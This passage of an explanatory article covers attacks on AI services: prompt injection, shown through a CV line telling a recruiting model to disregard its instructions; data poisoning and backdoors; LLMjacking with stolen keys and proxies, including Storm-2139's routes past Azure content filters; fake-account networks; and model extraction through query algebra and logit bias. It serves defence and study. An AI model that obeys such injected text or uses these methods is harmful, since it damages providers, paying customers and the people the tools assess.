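# How attackers target AI services: model theft, data poisoning and abuse of APIs

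## What an AI service exposes to attackers

An AI service is a machine-learning model that a company runs on its own computers and lets customers use over the internet. Criminals attack these services in some of the same ways they have attacked banks and shops for decades, by stealing passwords, opening fake accounts and breaking into networks. Other attacks work only against a system that has learned its behaviour from data. An attacker can copy a model by collecting its answers, or change what it does by planting text where its developers collect training data.

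### One product, from data to application

Suppose a software firm sells recruiters a tool that reads job applications and scores each candidate. The firm probably built the tool around a large language model rented from a larger developer, which trained the model to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this division of labour as common in generative AI. A weakness in the developer's model can therefore appear in every product that other firms build on it.

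The developer first has to collect text, and a large model may need trillions of tokens. Much of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker who buys a domain on the list can decide what the developer downloads from it. This is a form of data poisoning, which means placing or altering data so that a model that trains on it or consults it behaves as the attacker wants. The collected data may also be worth stealing if it includes private records or text that the developer has paid for.

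The developer then pre-trains the model, adjusting it until it predicts the collected text well. In fine-tuning, people supply a much smaller set of example answers and ratings, which push the model towards helpful replies and away from harmful ones. Those examples often come from many contributors, any of whom could be hostile. The training code is also exposed. Parts of it usually come from open-source libraries, and Vassilev and colleagues list even the random number generator among the components an attacker might tamper with.

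Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are stored in files, which a thief can copy like any others. Anyone who has them can run the model without going through its owner and retrain it to drop its refusals. An attacker who can write to the files can also swap in an altered model. Any firm that downloads a ready-made model from a third party runs a similar risk.

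Customers use a hosted model through an API, the interface through which programs send it requests, without having access to the model's weights. Each customer has an API key, a secret string that the developer uses to identify whom to bill. Someone who steals a key can run the model at the customer's expense. Paying customers can also abuse the service by seeking help with something the developer forbids, collecting answers to train a rival model, or sending inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process.

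The recruiting firm builds an application on the API. It writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every request, and connects the model to a database of applicants' personal details and perhaps to e-mail. The system prompt may contain trade knowledge and can leak easily. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset.

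The applicants can also attack the service, because they write text that the model will read. In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model follows as an instruction, against the intentions of the application's designer. The injection is direct if it comes from the user, and indirect if it is in a document, web page or e-mail that the application feeds to the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the system. If the model can also send e-mail or query the database, in the worst case an attacker can do whatever they could do with those tools directly.

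### How an intrusion unfolds

Security staff call the set of such openings a system's attack surface. A threat actor is a person or organisation that attacks the system. Analysts describe threat actors by their aims, resources and habits, since an amateur and an intelligence service are unlikely to choose the same route in. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, meaning what the attacker wants at one stage of an attack, and a technique as the "how". For example, an attacker whose tactic is to obtain account credentials might use the technique of copying them from a computer's memory.

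Four of the tactics MITRE defines come up often. Reconnaissance means gathering information to plan an attack. Initial access means getting into the network. Persistence means keeping that access, for instance with a hidden program that still runs after a restart. Exfiltration means stealing data by moving it out of the victim's systems.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a Lockheed Martin paper that first came out in 2011, put steps like these in order. They borrowed the phrase "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven phases:

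1. Reconnaissance: the intruders research and choose a target.
2. Weaponization: they pack malicious code into something they can deliver, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: they send it, by e-mail for example.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a software flaw or a careless user.
5. Installation: it sets up a way back in.
6. Command and control: the intruders open a channel to steer the machine remotely.
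7. Actions on objectives: they go after what they came for, most often data.

Each phase depends on the ones before it, so blocking any phase stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues also concluded that intruders lack the resources to build everything afresh each time, and that a new exploit is wasted if it arrives with tools or from servers that the defenders already recognise.

MITRE's ATT&CK, begun in 2013, is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Unlike the kill chain, it has no fixed order, because an intruder's aims change during an operation and some tactics may never appear. According to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026), the part that covers company networks and cloud systems had 15 tactics and 222 techniques. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) list new techniques that concern AI. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, which MITRE (2023) modelled on ATT&CK, covers attacks on AI systems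 specifically.

Both schemes can be applied to a theft from the American retailer Target. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) reports that in November and December 2013 thieves took about 40 million card numbers, along with the names, addresses and other details of up to 70 million customers. Senate staff analysed the theft phase by phase in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). One weak point was a small Pennsylvania supplier that had been given access to Target's network but did not appear to follow accepted security practice, according to G5 Cyber Security's summary of the findings, *Senate Report Analyzes Target Breach*. Once the thieves were inside, Target's software automatically warned that someone was installing malware. IBTimes UK reported that other warnings showed the route by which the data would leave. Target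 appears to have responded to neither set of warnings, and the data went to a server in Eastern Europe. The company therefore had a chance to stop the attack at the kill chain's installation phase and another at its last phase. In ATT&CK, the second set of warnings would fall under exfiltration.

### Three kinds of harm, and a poor fit

Security specialists traditionally group harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, and the Target theft breached it. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that authorized people can use it when they need it.

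Model theft is also a breach of confidentiality, whether the thief copies the weights or reconstructs the model from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this category "privacy" and include leaks of training data in it. Data poisoning harms integrity when it makes the model give the attacker's preferred output on chosen inputs, and availability when it degrades the model so badly that nobody can rely on it.

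API abuse is harder to classify. A flood of computationally demanding requests that slows the service for everyone is clearly an attack on availability. But thieves who run up a bill on a stolen key don't alter anything or need to read any more secrets, and the model serves them as it would a paying customer. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth heading, misuse, which covers attempts to get round the owner's restrictions on what a model may produce. This heading doesn't cover a thief who uses a stolen key to ask only permitted questions, and their taxonomy leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary security taxonomies.

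Model theft is an awkward fit too. After someone copies a model, the original remains intact, in service and as good as before. Its behaviour was never a secret in the usual sense, since the company routinely sends its answers to strangers. The owner loses exclusivity, because a rival can now offer something similar without paying for the research. That harm is more like the harm in a patent dispute than what Target's customers suffered. A company that watches only for altered files and interrupted service can easily miss the theft, because it causes neither.

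### What attackers can see and touch

Attackers' methods depend on what they can access. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read the answers, but they know little or nothing else about the system. This is the most realistic assumption, since any customer has this access. Some APIs return only text, while others also return the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens, which gives an attacker more information.

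White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including the weights. White-box attackers can calculate how a small change to the input will shift the output, whereas black-box attackers have to experiment. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test defences against the worst case. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as a model's architecture but not its weights.

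Outsiders can gain some of the advantages of insiders. Some developers publish their weights, which gives everyone white-box access to those models, and Vassilev and colleagues report that hostile inputs worked out on open models can also succeed against closed ones. Attackers can also get closer to white-box access by copying a model. Model extraction, the use of a model's answers to reconstruct its parameters or build a copy of its behaviour, is often a step towards a further attack. One way to build such a copy is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies legitimately distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner.

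Attackers may have access to the training data even if they have never queried the model or seen its weights. This access lets them plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the recruiting tool, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a CV. The tool could score every other CV normally, so a test on ordinary applications would probably not reveal the backdoor. To use it, the attackers must later submit the trigger to the finished model, which they can do by applying for a job if the product accepts applications from the public.

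### What carries over from ordinary security, and what is new

Much of ordinary security applies to AI services unchanged. Weights are files, API keys work like passwords, and AI companies depend on outside suppliers, as Target did. Conventional methods can also partly protect web-scale datasets from poisoning. A dataset's publisher can issue cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the data, so that developers can check that each download still matches. This catches pages changed after the publisher recorded them, but not pages that were already poisoned.

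The kill chain that Hutchins and colleagues describe, however, assumes an intruder who breaches a trusted boundary, establishes a presence behind it and acts from there. A customer who copies a model through its API only has to open an account, send questions and keep the answers. There is no malware to install or remote-control channel to maintain, so most of the phases at which a defender could interrupt the attack are missing. Each request may be one that an honest customer would send, so defenders have to judge the pattern across many requests and guess at the purpose behind it. They can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round both measures.

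Faults in a model are also harder to repair than faults in ordinary code. Programmers can usually find the faulty lines of code, change them and send out the fix. A fault that a model has learned has no single location, because training spreads what the model learns across its weights. To remove the influence of particular training records exactly, a developer must retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved version; quicker methods only approximate the result. Further training may not remove the fault either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after later users fine-tuned the model, and others in which they persisted through additional safety training. Developers can find and remove some backdoors, but most defences in this field have only been shown to work in tests and lack the mathematical proofs that cryptographers can often give.

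Prompt injection is harder still to fix because it exploits the way language models read any text. David C compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Those attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, largely because programmers adopted parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. A language model has no equivalent separation, so it receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to prioritise the designer's instructions, or mark off the untrusted text, which lowers the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

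That is a forecast, and he acknowledges that research on defences is active. His advice applies whether or not the forecast is right. Designers should limit what a deceived model can do, using ordinary software controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. A model that processes a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. In the recruiting tool, the model would only score the CV, and a person would decide whom to invite. A hidden line in the CV might still inflate the score, but it could not make the model send an invitation or open other candidates' files.

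## Stolen keys, fake accounts and the resale of model access

People who want to avoid paying for a commercial model, or to get around its developer's limits on who can use it and what it will do, can use someone else's account. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running large language models with stolen credentials at someone else's expense. They now also apply it to using private model servers that the owners left open to the internet. People trade both kinds of access, and the person who finds it is often not the one who uses it.

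### From a leaked key to a paying customer

Resellers of model access first need a supply of keys. Programmers sometimes expose keys by accident when they publish code that contains them, and thieves run software that searches public code for strings that look like keys. Other thieves break into a company's computers and copy the keys stored there. Some people open accounts under false names instead of stealing keys. The owner of a copied key notices nothing at this point because the key still works.

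Next the thief has to find out what the key gives access to. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a report for the cloud-security company Sysdig that gave the practice its name, describes how one group did this. The intruders got into a system through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied the credentials for a cloud account. They then looked for Claude, an Anthropic model that the cloud provider hosts for its customers. Their script could check credentials against ten services, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock.

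The script sent a request with a deliberate mistake in it, so the model never answered, and read the error that came back. An error about the mistake meant that the credentials could use the model, while a refusal of access meant that they couldn't. The thieves also checked with the cloud service whether the account's owner was recording prompts and answers. Amazon's standard log records each call to a model and the address it came from, but customers have to switch on a separate setting to save the text.

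A victim who looked at the log at this stage would have seen a few failed requests from an unfamiliar address. Brucato recommends an alert for such errors. The alert costs little and goes off before the thieves have spent any of the victim's money, though a firm's own programmers will probably also trigger it whenever they get a setting wrong.

Thieves with many keys then pool them behind a reverse proxy, a server that takes requests from many users and passes each one to a model with one of the keys attached. The users never see the keys, so they can't copy them and resell access themselves. If an owner cancels one key, the proxy can use another. In Sysdig's case, some of the requests carried a label matching OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program of this kind. Its documentation says that, for "privacy", the program never uses an Amazon key whose owner logs prompts. Full logging therefore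 helps investigators afterwards and also makes the key useless to anyone who runs the program unmodified.

The last step is to sell the access. Brucato inferred from the proxy that the intruders meant to sell to other criminals, which is plausible, though he reports no actual sale. Requests sent through the proxy appear in the victim's log under the proxy's address, so the victim can't tell from the address who sent them. The victim may not notice the theft until the bill arrives, or until its own requests fail because the thieves have used up the account's quota.

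The company could have stopped this attack much earlier by patching Laravel, which would have kept these intruders out. Even without the patch, the intruders could not have run AI models with credentials that lacked permission to use them. Cloud providers require customers to request access to a model before first using it, but approval is usually quick and for some models automatic, so Brucato thinks the step only slows attackers and warns against relying on it.

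### What a stolen account costs

Brucato put the possible cost to a victim at more than $46,000 a day. This is a calculated worst case, and he does not report that anyone received such a bill. He assumed that the thieves used Claude 2 up to Amazon's initial quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, which comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. He then multiplied by four, assuming the thieves would reach the quota in four of Amazon's regions at once, to get $46,080. A thief would have to use the full quota in all four regions day and night without anyone noticing, so most victims presumably lose less. But a thief who found an account with a more expensive model or a higher quota could exceed the figure.

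Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that model requests in these attacks rose tenfold during July 2024, and that the number of internet addresses taking part doubled over the first half of that year. These counts cover only what one company observed and began from a small base, so they are better evidence that the practice was spreading than of how common it had become.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) compares LLMjacking to cryptojacking, an older crime in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on someone else's computers, keep the coins and leave the owner to pay for the computing. In LLMjacking, too, the intruder profits and the victim pays, but the product is harder to sell. Coins are easy to sell, whereas a language model's answer is usually worth something only to the person who asked the question, so LLMjackers who don't need answers themselves have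 to find customers who do. That probably explains why LLMjacking has developed proxies and shopfronts that cryptojackers can manage without.

Cryptocurrency mining slows down the victim's computers, but work done with a stolen API key runs on the provider's hardware. An administrator who monitors only the victim's computers will therefore miss it.

### Selling access to other people's servers

Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. In December 2025 and January 2026 they ran honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do, and counted 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. The attackers were looking for AI systems that companies run themselves and leave reachable without a password, which anyone can use without stealing a key. A common example is a server running Ollama, a program for hosting a model on one's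 own hardware.

The researchers named the campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar and described its three parts as a scanner, a validator and a marketplace. Bots search the internet for open servers. Computers tied to the marketplace test the servers they find about two to eight hours later, on average, by trying dummy keys, listing the available models and judging the quality of the answers. The marketplace advertises itself as "The Unified LLM API Gateway" and sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the usual price. Its operators promote it on Discord and Telegram and accept cryptocurrency and PayPal.

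Cohen and Fogel have good evidence that the marketplace exists and that somebody using the alias "Hecker" runs it, since that name appeared in the greeting on its administration page. Their evidence that the same people do the scanning is thinner because it rests mainly on timing, and they acknowledge that the sellers may just be reading the results of public scans. The figure of 35,000 sessions also needs care because it appears to include traffic from a separate group with other aims, which made up 60 per cent of the attack traffic by late January. A honeypot also cannot measure how many customers the marketplace has or how much of what it sells came from hijacked servers.

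That separate group was probing for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to files, databases and other software. Depending on what the owner has connected, an intruder who reaches one of these servers could read source code, copy customer records or run commands on other machines. Cohen and Fogel interpreted the probing as preparation, and they don't describe a resulting break-in.

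Some people take over a server to use its model themselves. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that Sysdig observed on 12 June 2026, when someone connected an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server and used the server's model to make the tool's decisions. The tool identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, drafted an attack and searched any system it broke into for passwords. In one version, the model could only propose attacks, and an ordinary program checked whether they had worked. Because the tool sent its full instructions with every request, Sysdig could see how its author had built it. The author kept adding and rewriting stages during the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours. The tool reappeared two days later with those changes in place.

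Clark's subtitle says attackers used stolen computing power "to build" offensive tools, and that wording fits the evidence, because every target in the requests was on a private network. Some were practice applications that the tool's author had apparently set up, and others were in an address range used by a training site for security testers. Clark acknowledges that the tool's purpose is unclear and could be legitimate, but says that taking the computing power is illegal either way. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports a more worrying attempt, in which somebody used an exposed AI system to direct a hacking agent at a real French auction site. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. The two reports show people trying to use models they don't pay for to run attacks, but neither records a successful attack.

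Exposed Ollama servers appeal to attackers because they are free to use. Clark says that the tool made hundreds of model calls per attack, which would cost money through a commercial API. Some of its requests named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, which an Ollama server doesn't have, so the tool's author had evidently taken software that could use paid services and pointed it at a free substitute. The server's owner gets no invoice and would see only a busier machine. Clark points out that owners who leave a server open to the world are probably not reading its logs. Researchers he cites have catalogued roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama installations in more than 130 countries.

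### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Stolen keys also give attackers access to services that screen their customers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, where it restricts who may use them and filters both requests and results. In late July 2024 it noticed that people were using customers' keys to generate images its rules forbid, and its investigators concluded that the keys were stolen. Microsoft blames a group it calls Storm-2139. Most public information about the group comes from Microsoft's own claims as a party to a lawsuit.

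Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* sorts the network's members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users used them to make images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the tools worked together. A user typed a description of a picture into a program called de3u, without having to write any code. De3u sent the request to a reverse proxy, and together the two programs made it look like a legitimate customer's request, with a stolen key and matching account details. Azure produced the picture, and the proxy fetched it, saved a copy on a computer at an Amazon address and passed it back to the user. De3u also showed users when Azure had rejected a request on policy grounds,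 which Microsoft says helped them work out how to get round the filters. The system could also remove the hidden label that identifies a picture as AI-made.

The proxy software has the same name as the program that Sysdig had noticed a few months earlier. The code was publicly available, so the same people weren't necessarily behind both cases. The apparent reuse suggests that newcomers to the trade have to build little themselves.

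Microsoft's two accounts differ slightly on where the keys came from. In its public announcement, Microsoft says members used credentials "scraped from public sources". In the complaint, it says it does not know precisely how the defendants obtained all of the keys, and adds that at least one defendant had been active on a site where people trade stolen data. The difference matters for defence because a firm that never publishes a key is safe from scrapers but may still lose one in a break-in.

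The complaint describes seven alleged users, four of whom made abusive images of celebrities. The other three used stolen credentials to gain access but did not appear to generate anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. That kind of theft does not fit well into the US taxonomy of attacks described earlier.

CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* dates the original complaint to 19 December 2024. Microsoft brought it against ten people it could not yet name, under computer fraud, copyright and racketeering laws, among others. The court unsealed the filing in mid-January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The court also allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on.

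People on the group's channels tried to guess who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. One message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and suggested that its operators might be stealing millions from Azure. Microsoft published the message without confirming those figures, and the sender may well have wanted to make a rival look bad.

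On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people, one in Illinois and one in Florida, and was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason it dropped its civil claims against the Illinois developer, but it can bring them again. At the time, it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

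Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of the company's cases up to June 2026, reports that seizing Storm-2139's domains cut off the group's income. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other cases, but mentions no arrest or judgment for Storm-2139.

### Networks of accounts

A reseller who depends on stolen keys loses access whenever an owner cancels one. Accounts that the reseller opens under false names avoid this problem because they have no other owner. Resellers can use such accounts to run proxy networks, which pass many customers' requests to a model through accounts that the operator controls and so hide who is making them. Anthropic calls proxy networks of fraudulent accounts "hydra clusters" and has described one with over 20,000 accounts. A US government advisory of September 2026 called proxy networks that operate as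 relay services "transfer stations".

Such a network gives each customer one address to send requests to and one key. A proxy behind that address assigns each request to one of the accounts. This defeats controls that a provider applies to each account separately. If 20,000 accounts each send 50 requests a day, the network handles a million requests while every account looks like a light user's. If the provider closes 200 of them, 99 per cent remain. A single account may also carry requests from a student, a fraudster and a software firm on the same afternoon, which makes it hard to infer a purpose from its history. Anthropic says that rival laboratories have used these networks to collect its models' answers.

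Network operators may be able to buy fake accounts instead of creating them. Such accounts were sold in bulk well before there was demand for them to access language models. Microsoft says that Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them along with tools for getting past identity checks. Microsoft estimates that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 per cent after it seized the group's infrastructure. Buyers used these general Microsoft accounts for activities such as spam and extortion. A seller operating at that scale could presumably supply AI accounts too, although each one is more expensive to open if the provider requires a working payment card.

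Customers of these unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", also run a risk because they have to trust the seller about which model wrote the text they receive. The seller can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. A suspicious buyer could put the same questions to the reseller and to the developer's official API and compare the answers, but models often word their answers differently from one attempt to the next. The buyer would need to ask many questions to tell a substitute from ordinary variation, and the seller could still switch models after the test.

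Sellers can also hide a commercial model behind their own brand. The sellers of Xanthorox, a service that runs on commercial models, have promoted it to criminals as an independent model. Its customers may think they have escaped the big providers' rules and monitoring, but their requests still go to those providers. The providers could therefore cut the service off if they can work out which accounts belong to it.

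The malware HONESTCUE calls the API of Google's Gemini while it runs, so it needs a working key, which it either contains or fetches from elsewhere. An analyst who captures a copy may therefore be able to find the key and report it to Google. If Google cancelled the key, every copy using it would lose access to Gemini, at least until the attackers supplied another.

### Defences and their limits

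The simplest way to protect a key is to keep it out of published code. Companies can use secret scanning, software that searches code for anything resembling a key before publication. Microsoft tells its customers to scan samples and training material as well as finished programs. If a key has already been public, its owner has to cancel it, because deleting the page doesn't remove copies a thief has made. Secret scanning can't protect keys that intruders take from a private server.

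Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. A key that expires within the hour would leave very little time for testing and resale if key thieves take anything like the two to eight hours that Cohen and Fogel measured for open servers. Microsoft advises customers with live products to switch from keys to its identity system, which issues temporary tokens, or to replace their keys regularly. But the customer's software must be able to get a new credential whenever the old one expires, and an intruder who still controls the machine can often get one the same way.

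A spending cap limits the loss, but it can also take the product offline. In Brucato's worst case, the thieves spend $32 a minute across four regions, so a $500 daily cap would stop them after about 16 minutes. If the cap applied to the whole account, it would also stop the owner's product for the rest of the day. A firm can reduce the damage by giving each application its own key and cap. It should also set an alert well below the cap so that someone can investigate the spending before the service stops.

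Monitoring works best when the thief uses the key differently from its owner. Requests at three in the morning from an unfamiliar country are easy to spot in a small local firm's account, but much harder to spot if the company has customers around the world. Auth0, which sells login software, warns that thieves often use stolen keys in ways that resemble normal use, and recommends that companies first establish what their own normal use looks like. A reseller who makes only light use of each of a thousand stolen keys might stay within normal levels on all of them.

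Open servers are easier to deal with. Their owners should put a login in front of them and take them off the public internet unless they need to be there. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so the owner has to add the login separately. Clark recommends treating an exposed model server like an exposed database. The people who most need this advice may not know their company runs such a server, so Clark also tells companies to scan their own addresses as an attacker would.

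None of these measures helps a provider against someone who opens an account in a false name. The provider can check identities, but determined criminals have got through such checks elsewhere. Internet Cases' *Computer Crime* (2026) summarises a US court opinion of May 2026 in a case that Microsoft brought over fraudulently obtained certificates, which are digital credentials used to verify where software comes from. The defendants had used shell companies and forged government IDs to pass the identity checks, and they carried on after Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates. Forged papers and shell companies cost money, so identity checks may make a network of 20,000 accounts unprofitable even if they can't keep out a buyer who needs only one. They also burden honest customers, some of whom have good reasons not to hand over a passport.

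The provider can also look for connections between accounts. Thousands of supposedly unrelated customers might pay with the same few cards or sign up within minutes of one another. When the provider closes one group of accounts, another group might take over its traffic almost at once. These patterns can expose a network in which no single account looks suspicious, and the provider can then close all the accounts together before the operator can move customers to other accounts. But a university that buys access for its students also pays for many accounts with one card, and a class doing the same exercise will sign up at the same time and ask similar questions. A provider that closes linked accounts automatically will eventually lock out such a class, so it needs someone to review the cases and a quick way for customers to appeal.

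## How a model can be copied by querying it

Someone who copies a model can eventually do without the owner's service, unlike someone who resells access to it. How closely they can copy the model from its answers depends on the kind of model, how much detail the answers contain and what the copy is for.

### Three aims

A copier may want the model's exact parameters, the numbers that the owner's training produced. A less demanding aim is fidelity, where the copy gives the same answers as the original on every input, even when those answers are wrong. A third aim is accuracy, where the copy does a particular task about as well as the original. If the original answers that seven times eight is 54, a copy with perfect fidelity also answers 54, but a copier who wants only accuracy would prefer the correct answer, 56. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) use "fidelity" and "accuracy" in these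 senses in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

A spammer who copies a spam filter needs fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. He can try messages on the copy until one gets through, then send that message to the real filter, but this works only if both filters make the same mistakes. A firm that wants to sell a rival product needs accuracy and has no use for the original's errors. The model's exact parameters would serve both, but people have only managed to recover them from fairly simple models.

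### Solving for a simple model

By 2016 several cloud companies were renting out prediction models, most of them much simpler than today's language models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that customers could often work out the models' parameters with school algebra. The paper's simplest case is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability.

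Suppose the recruiting tool used logistic regression instead of a language model. It estimates the probability p that a candidate deserves an interview from years of experience (x₁) and spelling mistakes in the CV (x₂). The copier doesn't know the two weights, w₁ and w₂, or the constant, b. But the formula can be turned round so that each probability gives a linear equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

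Three unknowns need three equations, so the copier invents three candidates:

| Years | Mistakes | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0 | 2w₁ + b = 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | 4w₁ + b = 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.450 | −0.2 | 4w₁ + w₂ + b = −0.2 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2w₁ = 1, so w₁ is 0.5 and b is −1. Subtracting the second from the third gives w₂ = −1.2. The copier can now score any candidate without paying the service. For a candidate with six years' experience and two mistakes, the total is 3 − 2.4 − 1 = −0.4, which converts to a probability of 0.40, the same figure the service would have returned.

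A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if each adds new information. For example, an attacker copying a model that scores CVs could not work out its penalty for spelling mistakes by submitting only CVs without any. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a range of logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

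The researchers then attacked two live services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts instead of a real victim's. On Amazon's service, they used 650 queries to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. Copying a larger model, trained on census data, took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested.

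BigML, the other service, sold access to decision trees, which put an input through a series of questions until it reaches an end point. A tree has no equation to solve, but BigML returned a confidence score with each answer. The score often differed between end points, so it could serve as a label for the path the input had taken. The researchers could find each branch by changing one part of the input at a time and watching for a new label. They copied a credit-scoring tree exactly with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. BigML let a model's owner charge for each prediction, so a customer who needed more than 1,150 predictions had a financial reason to steal the tree.

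Small neural networks were harder to copy because their equations cannot be solved directly, so the attacker has to approximate a solution. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

A copy can also expose the training data. Earlier researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by querying it about 20,600 times per person, or roughly 800,000 times for all 40 people in its training set. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, about a twentieth as many, and then reconstructed the 40 faces from the copy. The model's owner would have seen those queries but not the reconstruction.

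### One layer of a language model

These methods don't scale up to large language models. A language model takes tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. It is also far larger, has components that the older methods can't handle, and returns outputs with limited precision. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output and targeted only the last layer.

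Just before it produces a token, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list of scores is much longer than the hidden vector. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

The attack works because the model's list of token scores is longer than the hidden vector that produces it. In a model with four tokens and only two hidden numbers, two prompts might produce the scores (1, 1, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 5, 5), and a third might produce (3, 2, 8, 9), which is the sum of the first two. Every further list will also be some combination of the first two, because the model has only two numbers to vary. Mathematicians call the number of independent lists the rank, and here it equals the length of the hidden vector.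 An attacker can find that length by collecting score lists until new ones stop increasing the rank.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose sizes they already knew. Their estimates were exact or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and on inspection found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. An attacker can also recover the matrix itself from the same lists, but can't distinguish the true matrix from one with its columns blended together, because a matching change in the hidden vectors would produce the same scores.

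Commercial APIs did not return scores for every token. OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower any token's score, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used this feature to push a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had recovered the scores for all tokens.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reports tests, carried out with OpenAI's permission, on five of the company's models that were on sale on 1 January 2024. Finding that the model ada had a hidden size of 1,024 cost about $1, and recovering its last layer cost $4. For babbage, with a hidden size of 2,048, the costs were $2 and $12. Measuring the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. Their last layers were not extracted, but the paper estimates that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000. It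 omits the two models' hidden sizes at OpenAI's request.

OpenAI has since retired ada and babbage, and both OpenAI and Google have changed their APIs to block this attack or make it more expensive. The attack also recovers only the matrix of a model's last layer, which in a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters holds about 131 million numbers, or 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate practical use for this matrix and no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes slightly further by showing that, if a narrow layer lies just below the last one, the outputs can reveal its width, though this is still far from recovering its weights.

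### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Distillation avoids these obstacles because the copier is only trying to make the student accurate. The copier collects the teacher's answers to a chosen set of questions, perhaps throws out the wrong ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student can have a different design from the teacher, and the copier doesn't need to know anything about the teacher's weights.

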